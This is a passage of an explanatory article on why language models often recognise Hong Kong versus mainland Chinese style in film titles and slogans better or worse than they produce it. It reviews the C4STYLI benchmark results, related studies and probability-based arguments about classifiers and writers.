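# The gap between recognising and producing cultural style in language models

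## What it means to recognise a cultural style and to produce one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often tell which culture a piece of writing comes from, but they often fail to write in that culture's style when asked. How serious this failure is depends on what "style" means.

*Sleepless in Seattle*, a 1993 American film about a widower whose son gets him to talk on the radio about the wife he misses, has different Chinese titles in mainland China and Hong Kong. The mainland title means "Sleepless Night in Seattle" and keeps the city and the insomnia. The Hong Kong title, which means "The Sky of Destiny", drops both and indicates what kind of story to expect. The pair comes from *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark, a standard set of test items, made from film titles and advertising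 slogans from the two places.

A cultural style is a tendency across many texts, and any single text may go against it. Tsoi (2022), in *Translation of Hollywood Film Titles*, collected the Chinese titles of 2,472 Hollywood films from 1989 to 2018. Mainland translators tended to keep a foreign place name by spelling out its sound in Chinese characters, while Hong Kong translators tended to write something new. For example, the mainland title of *Nights in Rodanthe* kept "Rodanthe", but the Hong Kong title was "The Last First Love". One exception is *J. Edgar*, the film about the FBI director. Its Hong Kong title kept the initial and the name, and its mainland title changed them to "Hoover".

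Cultural style is the way members of a culture tend to phrase a given content, as distinct from the content itself. Wang and colleagues borrow a stricter definition from stylistics, in which style is a choice among grammatical wordings that mean the same thing. Their own example fits this definition poorly, since "The Sky of Destiny" does not mean "Sleepless Night in Seattle". The two titles share only the film they name. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) come closer to the strict definition in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*. They took a short exchange between friends about a failed exam and had a model write the same reply in several tones. In the proud version, the speaker calls the failure a turning point and promises to pass every future exam. In the neutral one, the speaker reports that it led to a better study routine, and in the humble one, the speaker treats it as a reminder to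 work harder. The proud speaker's promise adds a little content, but the message stays roughly constant, and people from different countries can disagree about which wording is most fitting.

### Style, facts, values and dialect

Most tests of "cultural awareness" measure effects of culture on language other than style. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes linguistic form and style from the knowledge that members of a culture assume they share, the topics they care to talk about, and their values.

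Facts about a culture are the easiest to distinguish from its style. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More et al., 2026) asked people across India about harvest festival games. People in the south named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and people in central India named kite flying. Someone could know both answers without knowing how a Tamil writer would phrase an invitation to either event.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes two slogans against drink-driving that help separate style from values. A mainland Chinese slogan from 2011 translates as "If you drink, don't drive. If you drive, don't drink." A Hong Kong slogan from 2024 is closer to "Drink Drunk, Crash to Pieces", and each half of the original ends in a doubled, rhyming syllable. Both take the same moral position on the same danger, so the difference between them is almost entirely in the phrasing.

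Dialect is harder to separate from cultural style, because it too concerns how people say a thing. A dialect is a regional variety of a language with its own vocabulary and grammar. Hong Kong's version of *The 40-Year-Old Virgin* replaces "virgin" with a rude Cantonese word for "stupid", and Tsoi notes that 98.97% of that word's uses in one large corpus come from Hong Kong. Anyone who knows the word can tell where the title is from without understanding how Hong Kong titles work. The word is a surface cue, which is a single word or marker that reveals a text's origin regardless of how the text is built. "The Sky of Destiny" has no surface cue. Any reader of Chinese knows its words, and it is recognisable as a Hong Kong title because it abandons the original title and names the theme.

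Style in this sense also varies between languages, as Hershcovich and colleagues show with offers of help. A Polish speaker can politely phrase an offer as a command, but an English speaker would find that rude and would phrase it as a question.

### What a language model does with a text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model can continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and usually also on judgements about which of several answers is better. Those judgements favour some ways of writing over others, whether or not anyone had culture in mind.

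The user gives the model a text, called the prompt. The model replies one fragment at a time, calculating at each step how likely every possible next fragment is. To do this, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations. Researchers can record these activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to test what information they hold. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), for instance, looks for the place inside a model where academic prose written under a British persona begins to differ from prose written under a Chinese one.

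A single network therefore does both jobs. Identifying where a title comes from requires one correct answer, while writing a title requires a series of choices, each among thousands of alternatives, that must sound right together.

### How researchers test recognition and production

Recognition means correctly identifying the culture of a text or of the person one is talking to. Production means writing new text whose style members of the target culture would accept as their own. People can also have one ability without the other. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) distinguish between saying "pop" for a fizzy drink, which marks an American as Midwestern, and knowing that Midwesterners say it. A New Yorker can know this without using the word themselves.

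Recognition is easy to test when a text's origin is on record. For example, a researcher can show the model a film title, ask whether it comes from Hong Kong or the mainland, and check the answer against the place of release. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Recall is calculated separately for each culture, as the share of its texts that the model labels correctly. The chance level is the score expected from guessing.

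Suppose a model sees 100 Hong Kong titles and 100 mainland titles and calls nearly everything mainland:

| True origin | Labelled Hong Kong | Labelled mainland | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hong Kong titles | 8 | 92 | 8% |
| 100 mainland titles | 1 | 99 | 99% |

It labels 107 out of 200 correctly, an accuracy of 53.5%, when random guessing would get about 50%. Someone who saw only the 99% would think the model recognises mainland style very well, but it can barely tell the two styles apart. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in one of Google's Gemma models, whose recall on film titles was 99.1% for the mainland and 8.3% for Hong Kong.

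The chance level also depends on the mix of texts in the test and on how answers are marked. If 80 of 100 texts come from the mainland, a program that always answers "mainland" scores 80%. Havaldar and colleagues asked five models to pick the most fitting of five replies for a given culture, and counted a choice as correct if it fell within the range that annotators from that country had accepted. In their example, the range includes three of the five replies, so a random guess would be right 60% of the time. Average accuracy ran from 49% for India to 64% for America. Because the accepted range, and therefore the chance level, varies between conversations, it is hard to say how much better than guessing the models did.

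To test production, a researcher gives the model a film's English title and plot and asks for a Chinese title. The request may name the target culture (explicit prompting) or leave the model to infer it from the language or context (implicit prompting). Many different titles could be good, so the result has to be judged, either by people from the culture or by a scoring classifier, a separate program trained on real texts to decide which culture's style a new text shows. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026), a study of English dialects, used both. It had a classifier for three national varieties of English, and two native or near-native speakers of each target dialect compared outputs without knowing which model had written them. Human judges are slow, expensive and usually few. A classifier can score thousands of texts, but it makes mistakes, and it can give a text a high score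 for the same surface cues that might have misled the model.

Production scores, like recognition scores, can be lopsided. A model that writes every title in the mainland style will do very well when asked for mainland titles and very badly when asked for Hong Kong ones. A production score for one culture therefore means little without the score for the other.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

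Nearly all of this research lets a country or a region stand for a culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 studies, counted 37 that used region as the stand-in, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. Zhou and colleagues found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality. These stand-ins are practical because researchers can establish where a work was released or what nationality an annotator holds, but they can't look up a person's culture in a database.

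A national label such as "Indian" covers a great deal of variety. Madhusudan and colleagues asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs. Every region had an agreed answer on 132 questions, but all five regions gave the same answer on only 52 of those (39.4%). Five people is a small sample for a region, and the marking was strict ("silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers), so the true amount of agreement may well be higher. The questions were also about customs, and style could vary more or less than customs do. But "Indian" was clearly too coarse a label for many of the questions. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and listed six recurring faults, including equating nation states with cultures and treating one annotator as the voice of a whole culture.

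The stand-ins still have some use. Bagheri Nezhad (2026) calls them partial windows in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, which seems about right. Film titles give a narrow view, because the label records where a distributor released the film and the title was written by people whose job is to sell tickets. A model that recognises "mainland style" in such titles has learned something about film marketing on the mainland, but perhaps not much about how a family in Harbin writes to its relatives.

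### The question and four possible answers

A model that correctly labels a text as coming from some culture may not write in that culture's style itself. People who can do one can usually do the other, but a model may have a recognition-production gap, which is a difference between how well it recognises a cultural style and how well it produces it. There are four main accounts of where such a gap comes from.

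The gap between recognising and producing a cultural style has four possible explanations. Recognition and production may be separate abilities, so that a model can be good at either without the other. The model's recognition may be shallow, based on surface cues that help little in composing a text. The model may be able to write in the style but not do so by default. Measurement may also create part of the gap, because the two tests differ in difficulty and marking, so even a writer equally good at both would score differently on them. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

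There is little direct evidence, because few tests hold the content roughly fixed and judge the phrasing. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) observe in *From annotation to reasoning* that cultural benchmarks often test factual knowledge, agreement with survey answers, or recognition of a meaning fixed in advance. Three related bodies of work can help if interpreted with some care.

Work on cultural facts often compares choosing an answer with supplying one. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tests eight models on questions about the Igbo of Nigeria, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and reports a gap between the two. This resembles the gap in style, but a phrasing can't be right or wrong in the way a factual answer can. Units of measurement make a cleaner test. A model may give an oven temperature in Fahrenheit despite every sign that its user lives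 in Germany, and this error is easy to check. However, units are a convention, which a model can follow without any sense of style.

Dialect is the closest parallel to cultural style. Painter and colleagues imagine three customers complaining about a late parcel, one in Indian English, one in Northern British English and one in Australian English. They write that a current model will understand all three and answer each in standard American English. The parallel is inexact because dialect has markers that a program can count, and because a model can understand a complaint in Indian English without recognising it as Indian.

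## The experiment on Hong Kong and mainland Chinese style

The most direct evidence for a gap between recognising and producing cultural style comes from C4STYLI, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Eighteen language models labelled real film titles and advertising slogans as Hong Kong or mainland Chinese, and the same models wrote new ones in the style of a specified region.

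Hong Kong and the mainland suit this experiment because their formal writing is so similar. Hong Kong's main spoken language is Cantonese, which Mandarin speakers can't follow. But *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on building a Cantonese model, explains that formal writing in Hong Kong follows a standard close to Mandarin, and that written Cantonese has long had a reputation as informal or vulgar. Hong Kong and mainland titles are therefore often in much the same written language, and a reader has to tell them apart by their phrasing. Because of this convention, language models also have little distinctively Hong Kong text to learn from.

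### The titles and slogans

C4STYLI contains 1,530 film titles and 2,837 slogans. The titles come in pairs, with a Hong Kong and a mainland name for the same film. The slogans are less closely matched. The published scores imply that about three in five test slogans came from the mainland, so many of those can't have a Hong Kong counterpart. Some of the difference between the Hong Kong and mainland slogans may therefore reflect what they advertise.

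Hong Kong uses traditional Chinese characters and the mainland uses simplified ones, so a model could sort nearly all the original texts by script alone. Wang and colleagues therefore first converted the script so that it no longer revealed a text's origin. In their prompt for film titles, they also tell the model that they scrambled the script on purpose and that it should not judge by script.

Script can affect a model's answers even when the question isn't about origins. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, such as a computer mouse, and asked for the right word. Each definition was given in both simplified and traditional characters. Ten of the models gave the locally correct word significantly more often in simplified characters, and all 11 were more likely to give the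 other region's word in traditional characters. Qwen-1.5 identified a pineapple from a definition in simplified characters but called it a papaya when the definition was in traditional ones. The study compared the mainland with Taiwan, but Hong Kong also uses traditional characters, and Wang and colleagues saw one model reverse its verdict on a Hong Kong title when only the script changed.

Converting a Hong Kong slogan to simplified characters removes the easiest clue to its origin, but the slogan can still contain a Cantonese word that reveals it. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far Hong Kong expressions lie from those of four other Chinese-speaking regions in a language model's internal activations. The distance was 1.215 for informal expressions in traditional characters, 0.75 after conversion to simplified characters, and 0.11 after rewriting in formal standard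 Chinese as well. Local words and grammar thus accounted for more of the distance than the script did.

Wang and colleagues also measured how the two sets of texts differ. On their measure of distance from the English title, Hong Kong titles averaged 0.617 and mainland titles 0.447, which agrees with Tsoi's finding that mainland translators stay closer to the original. English words made up 12.36% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in Hong Kong slogans and 1.47% in mainland ones. The ratio of modifiers, such as adjectives, was 51.79% for Hong Kong and 34.67% for the mainland.

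These measurements confirm that Hong Kong and mainland style differ in ways a model could learn, but the differences are not all of the same kind. An English word in a slogan is only a surface cue, while how far a film's Chinese title departs from its English one reflects a decision about how to name the film, which no single word reveals.

### The recognition test

Wang and colleagues set aside 520 titles and 550 slogans for testing. The model saw each title with the film's English title and a plot summary, and each slogan with the brand, product and year of release. This context lets a model judge how freely a translator treated a title, which it could not do from the Chinese alone. For slogans, the context may unintentionally make the test easier, because a brand name can suggest where an advertisement ran. For example, China Life, one of the brands in the benchmark, is a mainland insurer.

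The prompts also described the two styles. The title prompt explained that mainland titles tend towards word-for-word translation and a formal tone, while Hong Kong titles often rewrite the original and sound more like everyday speech. The slogan prompt listed puns, Cantonese expressions and mixtures of Chinese and English as signs of Hong Kong style. Because the models could apply these descriptions to the texts without already knowing how the styles differed, a good score is weaker evidence of independent cultural knowledge than it would be if the prompts had left the descriptions out.

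Each model's score is an average over four versions of the prompt, two of which included three labelled examples. According to the paper, the versions also differed in whether they were in Mandarin or Cantonese, but the prompts printed in its appendix have the same standard Chinese wording in simplified and traditional characters. This may be why accuracy differed by an average of only 3.9 percentage points between prompts. Changing the language itself can have a much larger effect. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, one of Meta's Llama models scored 99.0% in one of the benchmark's three language settings and 46.1% in another.

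Two people did the same labelling task as the models, and they were right about 89.7% of the titles and 93.3% of the slogans. Their agreement with each other was 0.613 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people who know both places disagree about a fair number of these texts. The best model on titles was Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 79.9%. The best on slogans was its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-32B, with 83.1%. (The number before the B is a model's size in billions of adjustable numbers.)

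Most models fell well short of this. The 18 models averaged 65% on titles, where guessing would get about half right, and 75% on slogans, where always answering "mainland" would get about 60%.

Training on Cantonese did not reliably help. SenseChat-5-Cantonese labelled every mainland slogan correctly but recognised only 16.4% of the Hong Kong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Cantonese training text may be too scarce and contain too many labelling errors, and that written and spoken Cantonese differ. The account of Hong Kong's writing habits in *CantoneseLLM v2* makes the scarcity of text and the difference between written and spoken Cantonese plausible reasons. A model may also learn Cantonese well from conversation without learning how Hong Kong advertisers write.

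### The production test

For the production test, Wang and colleagues kept the contexts, removed the texts and used explicit prompts to ask each model to write its own title or slogan. They gave no examples this time, because some models relied on them so heavily that it was hard to assess the models' own ability.

Wang and colleagues built two classifiers to score texts, one for titles and one for slogans. For each, they ran texts through Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, averaged the activations from two of its late layers, and trained a small network to predict the region from the result. The title classifier is 82.13% accurate and the slogan classifier is 89.73% accurate. A text passes if the classifier assigns it to the region named in the prompt.

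Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the 18 models in the test, labelled only 66.1% of titles and 70.7% of slogans correctly when asked directly. The classifiers using its activations were considerably more accurate, though they had the advantage of training on more than a thousand labelled titles and more than two thousand labelled slogans. Even so, the result suggests that a model can hold information about style that it does not use in its answers.

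Wang and colleagues also had people judge some of the writing, using 240 titles and 240 slogans from each of three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering). One judge from Hong Kong and one from the mainland decided whether each text was closer to Hong Kong style, closer to mainland style, or not clearly either. A third judge settled disagreements. The judges agreed with one another more than the two people in the recognition test did (0.776 against 0.613). Wang and colleagues chart these verdicts and discuss them together with the classifier scores, but they don't report how often the judges and the classifiers agreed.

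Passing does not require a model to fully produce the style, because a title can be closer to Hong Kong style than to mainland style and still be one that no Hong Kong distributor would use. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the clearest contrast when naming *Materialists*, a film about a New York matchmaker. Its mainland title was the Chinese for "Materialists", while its Hong Kong title, "A New York Love Dilemma", dropped the original, as "The Sky of Destiny" did.

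The model's slogans for China Life were less convincing. The mainland version promised to safeguard the customer's peace for a lifetime, and the Hong Kong version promised to protect every family in Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues complain that the model often inserts the name "Hong Kong" and misses the humour of the city's advertising. The name is an obvious surface cue, but a Hong Kong reader learns nothing about style from it.

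The table gives the results for all 18 models. The first two columns of numbers show how many real texts each model labelled correctly, and the other four show how many of its own texts passed.

| Model | Titles recognised | Slogans recognised | Hong Kong titles passed | Mainland titles passed | Hong Kong slogans passed | Mainland slogans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 81.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
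| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 81.9% | 93.6% | 73.2% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.5% | 68.7% | 74.3% | 36.5% | 44.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.4% | 69.9% | 78.6% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 55.8% | 69.1% | 82.8% | 21.5% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 54.7% | 74.6% | 79.6% | 72.2% | 58.6% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 60.4% | 77.9% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 70.2% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 82.4% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
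| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 74.5% | 75.4% | 88.6% | 81.4% | 53.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 76.1% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 54.7% | 46.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6% | 83.1% | 84.9% | 76.1% | 48.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.9% | 81.0% | 84.4% | 79.3% | 52.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1% | 70.7% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 42.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.5% | 73.3% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 48.2% | 61.4% |
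| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% | 70.6% | 83.1% | 69.2% | 49.0% | 60.9% |
| SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 62.3% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 57.6% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| SenseNova-V6-5-Turbo | 65.2% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 57.1% | 50.2% | 62.1% |

### Titles and slogans

Slogans were easier for the models to recognise than titles but harder to write. Every model except SenseChat-5-Cantonese labelled slogans more accurately than titles. In the writing task, 16 of the 18 models scored higher on titles when their scores for the two regions are averaged. The exceptions were two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. Across all the models, 73% of the titles passed, compared with 58% of the slogans.

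Wang and colleagues attribute this to length. A film title is usually a few characters long, so readers have few clues to its style and writers have few chances to go wrong. Slogans are longer and richer in style, which makes them easier to label but harder to write. The human scores offer some support, since people also found slogans slightly easier to label.

But length can't explain the differences between the regions, which appear when the same results are averaged separately for Hong Kong and the mainland:

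| Average of 18 models | Hong Kong | Mainland |
|---|---|---|
| Real titles recognised | 65% | 66% |
| Real slogans recognised | 54% | 89% |
| New titles passed | 81% | 65% |
| New slogans passed | 53% | 63% |

The models' better accuracy on slogans came entirely from the mainland ones. They recognised a smaller share of Hong Kong slogans than of Hong Kong titles, and were also much less successful at writing the slogans. For the mainland, recognition was much better for slogans than for titles, while production barely changed. The overall reversal is real, but it combines these two patterns. Part of the mainland improvement must also come from the models' tendency to label uncertain cases "mainland" when classifying slogans. The human labellers had no such tendency, and recognised 94.8% of Hong Kong slogans and 92.2% of mainland ones.

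The models' success with Hong Kong titles has another possible explanation. Hong Kong translators often depart from the English, so a classifier may label almost any free rewriting of a title as Hong Kong. A mainland title usually has to stay close to the original and still sound natural, which leaves fewer acceptable answers. Gemma-3-4b's results fit this idea. The classifier labelled 82.8% of its titles as Hong Kong when it was asked for Hong Kong titles, and 78.5% when it was asked for mainland ones. The request made almost no difference, so the model's high Hong Kong score reflects how it writes titles in general.

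### Models that are good at one task and poor at the other

Two comparisons show that the models that recognise a style best often do not write it best. The averages alone could not rule out a close link between the two abilities.

Qwen2.5-32B recognised slogans more accurately than any other model, at 83.1%, but only 48.9% of the Hong Kong slogans it wrote passed. Gemma-3-27b was less accurate at recognition, at 77.9%, but 70.2% of its Hong Kong slogans passed, the highest share of any model. The recognition gap between the two models was wider for Hong Kong slogans alone. Qwen2.5-32B recognised 75.1% of the real ones, and Gemma-3-27b recognised only 56.7%.

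Gemma-3-27b changed its slogans much more than Qwen2.5-32B did when the prompt named Hong Kong instead of the mainland. The classifier labelled 70.2% of Gemma's output as Hong Kong style for Hong Kong prompts and 37.9% for mainland prompts, compared with 48.9% and 35.9% for Qwen. Gemma's lead in writing therefore does not come from making every slogan sound like Hong Kong.

The second comparison involves only Gemma-3-12b. It strongly favoured the mainland label, so it recognised only 8.3% of the real Hong Kong titles, but 79.6% of the Hong Kong titles it wrote passed. Unlike the smaller Gemma model, it also changed its style on request, and 72.2% of its mainland titles passed. It could hardly have done this without having learned some difference between the two styles.

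Gemma-3-12b's trouble may therefore lie in how it answered the labelling question. It recognised 45.9% of the Hong Kong slogans when asked the same kind of question, which is still poor but far better than its score on titles.

Extra reasoning did not close the gap between recognising and producing style either. With thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2's recognition accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.5% on titles but fell from 82.4% to 75.4% on slogans. Its success in writing Hong Kong slogans also fell, from 64.9% to 53.6%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop. The model may reason its way to an obvious solution, such as naming the city, but the published examples are too few to test this.

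### The claim that the two abilities are decoupled

Wang and colleagues conclude that recognition and production are "decoupled", meaning that a model can identify a style accurately without being able to write in it. The scores support this claim, since Qwen2.5-32B did well on the recognition test but did not write successfully in the style. Gemma-3-12b failed the recognition test but still wrote successfully.

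Recognition and production can be decoupled and still be related. Among the four Qwen2.5 models, which differ mainly in size, both improved from the smallest model to the largest for film titles, but only recognition improved for slogans. Recognition of titles rose from 59.8% to 79.9%, and the share of the models' own titles that passed rose from 65% to 82%, averaged over the two regions. Recognition of slogans rose from 76.1% to 81.0%, with a peak of 83.1% for the 32B model, while the share of the models' own slogans that passed fell slightly, from 58% to 57%.

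*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial link in literary translation. The study tested models on sentences with culture-specific items, taken from novels, in 12 combinations of source and target language. In its example of a poor translation, a pipa, a Chinese lute, becomes a banjo. Models generally translated an item better when they had knowledge of its meaning, but they often failed to use that knowledge. Style was only one part of the marking, so this evidence about cultural knowledge supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion indirectly.

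Yuan and colleagues also tested the same four sizes of Qwen2.5 on translation. Another language model scored the translations on a seven-point scale, and the average rose steadily with model size, from 4.10 to 4.91. The larger models were evidently better at translating cultural content, so a general lack of progress in writing is unlikely to explain why slogan results in C4STYLI stayed flat as model size increased. However, a slogan writer has to invent the content and wording, whereas a translator gets the content and much of the wording from the source text.

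The experiment does not establish why the models' ability to recognise style differs from their ability to produce it. A further test, in which Wang and colleagues shuffled the words of each text, suggests that the models rely on surface cues for Hong Kong style. The scores may also exaggerate the gap.

### Newer models

All 18 models in the study are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and several were small even for their time. The Qwen2.5 models date from September 2024 and the Qwen3 models from April 2025. The study includes no Claude or Gemini models. Its exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current systems.

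Nobody appears to have repeated both tests on newer models. The closest recent work, a November 2026 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tests only whether models understand regional expressions. It has 2,607 multiple-choice questions written by people from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. For each question, the model reads a conversation containing a local expression and selects the interpretations that fit. More than one can be correct, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others.

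The 11 models averaged 58.1% on mainland questions and 39.4% on Hong Kong ones, while people scored 85.6% and 81.5%. Individual models varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8% on Hong Kong questions, nearly the human score and slightly above its mainland score of 78.8%. GPT-5.1, a later model than the GPT-4.1 in C4STYLI, scored 81.0% for the mainland but only 61.5% for Hong Kong. SEA-LION-27B, a model aimed at Southeast Asia, scored 67.7% for the mainland and 8.5% for Hong Kong.

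Most of the Hong Kong questions are in Cantonese, so these scores measure knowledge of a different spoken language as well as of local culture. They still show that progress on Chinese in general does not bring equal progress on Hong Kong, and that at least one model can interpret Hong Kong expressions about as well as people do. None of the models in this newer test had to write a Hong Kong slogan, so it is unknown whether such a model would write a better one than those in C4STYLI.

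## The view that recognition and production are separate abilities

A model such as Qwen2.5-32B, which labelled slogans well but wrote Hong Kong slogans badly, may have the knowledge needed to recognise a style but lack the knowledge needed to produce it. Probability theory shows that this is possible in principle, since even a perfect classifier can lack what is needed for writing. It is less clear whether language models are like this, because they learn to label and to write through largely the same training, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

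### What a classifier needs and what a writer needs

Suppose that a slogan is equally likely to come from Hong Kong or the mainland before anyone reads it. Let p(x|HK) be the share of Hong Kong slogans that take the form x, and p(x|CN) the share of mainland slogans that do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning back from evidence to its source, then gives the probability that x comes from Hong Kong:

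p(HK|x) = p(x|HK) / (p(x|HK) + p(x|CN))

Doubling both shares leaves the answer unchanged, so only their ratio matters. If a slogan is 20 times as common in Hong Kong as on the mainland, it is about 95% certain to come from Hong Kong, whether it makes up half of the city's slogans or one in a million. A classifier can therefore be perfect without any information about how common a slogan is. But for a model to write as people in Hong Kong do, it has to produce each kind of slogan about as often as they do, which means sampling from p(x|HK) itself.

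An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are only four types of slogan:

| Type of slogan | Share of Hong Kong slogans | Share of mainland slogans | Probability of being from Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordplay | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Plain | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Names the city | 5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| Formal | 15% | 64.75% | 19% |

Naming the city is the surest sign that a slogan is from Hong Kong, but only one Hong Kong slogan in 20 does it. A writer that always used the surest sign would name the city every time, and a classifier would pass everything it wrote. A writer that matched Hong Kong's real habits would score lower, at about 70%. The classifier would pass the 55% of its slogans that use wordplay or name the city and fail the 15% that are formal. The remaining 30% are plain, and about half of those would pass if the classifier guessed.

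The same classifier is also compatible with very different writers. In an imaginary second Hong Kong, 12% of slogans use wordplay, 32% are plain, 41% name the city and 15% are formal. In an imaginary second mainland, the shares are 1.2%, 32%, 2.05% and 64.75%. The ratio of the Hong Kong share to the mainland share is the same as before for each kind of slogan, so the best classifier gives the same answer, with the same confidence, for every slogan. But a good writer for the second Hong Kong would name the city about eight times as often as a good writer for the first, and the classifier alone cannot show which of the two to imitate.

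Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) proved in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* that some collections of languages allow generation but not prediction, while others allow prediction but not generation. A language here is any infinite set of strings. In generation, an opponent secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one, and the player must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. In prediction, a learner must be able to tell whether a given string belongs to the language.

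Generation can succeed alone if every language in the collection contains the same infinite set of simple sentences, because a player can produce those forever without learning what else the chosen language contains. Like the writer that names the city every time, this player is never wrong but covers only a small part of the language. The theorems concern which strings belong to a language, not how often people use them, so they leave out the part of the slogan example that matters most for style.

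A model can pick right answers on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose from the options alone. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where each question has two options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten and guessing would get about 10%. The model could tell right options from wrong ones by differences in the options themselves, but it could not have produced the right answers unaided, because it did not know the questions.

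### Whether a good writer can also recognise

The ratio argument concerns whether a classifier could write. Language models start with the opposite ability, because pretraining teaches them to predict text and only indirectly to label it. A model that had learned to predict both Hong Kong and mainland slogans would hold something like p(x|HK) and p(x|CN), and could classify a slogan by dividing one by the other. In the example, the values of 0.50 and 0.05 for wordplay give a 91% probability that the slogan is from Hong Kong. On this reasoning, a model that writes well in both styles should be able to recognise them without learning to do so separately.

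However, a model may not do this division when a user asks where a slogan comes from, so its answer may be inconsistent with the probability it would give the slogan when writing one.

Research on authorship suggests that a model's ability to recognise a style can differ a good deal from its ability to produce one. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts in a neutral style. They then showed a model one text in both its neutral and original versions, followed by only the neutral version of a second text. They measured how much probability the model gave to the second text's original wording. If the same person wrote both texts, the first pair should make that wording more probable.

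This method was substantially better at telling whether two texts had the same author than asking models of similar size directly. The probabilities that the models assigned to text thus contained information about style that their answers did not reflect, much as Qwen3-8B's activations predicted a slogan's region better than its answers did. But assigning a high probability to an existing text is easier than composing one, so the result does not show that the models could have written in these authors' styles.

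The disagreement also appears with simple word meanings. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly a model endorses an answer when asked about it with how likely it is to give that answer itself. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the correlation between the two was 0.76 for naming the category a thing belongs to and 0.58 for finding a synonym that fits a sentence, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model agreed that a poodle is a mammal, but it was unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It also answered no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most likely continuation for olives.

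Some disagreement of this kind is harmless. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right answers to the same medical question, and a sensible speaker will accept both but mostly say the first. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how judging and answering should be related in an agent whose beliefs are consistent:

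odds that y is right = (probability of giving y when asked for a right answer / probability of giving y when asked for a wrong answer) × r

The correction r compares how readily the agent would pick y as a wrong answer, when it believes y is wrong, with how readily it would pick y as a right answer, when it believes y is right. If word frequency affects both choices equally, r is 1 and has no effect. The remaining expression has the same form as the ratio in the slogan example because, in both cases, how common an answer is affects how often people give it but not whether it is correct.

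Real models fit this relationship only loosely. On instruction-following tasks, the correlation between Gemma-2-9b's judgements and its raw writing probabilities was 0.16. Dividing the writing probabilities by the probability of the text as a wrong answer raised the correlation to 0.25, and dividing by the probability of the text with no question raised it to 0.44. Ignoring frequency therefore accounted for part of the apparent inconsistency, but much of it remained. The formula also depends on r being close to 1, which is very hard to check.

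### The Generative AI Paradox

In 2023 the best-known evidence for separate abilities pointed in the opposite direction from C4STYLI. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) argued that models learn to produce good outputs more readily than they learn to understand them. By their account, a model that writes as well as a person should understand what it writes less well than that person would.

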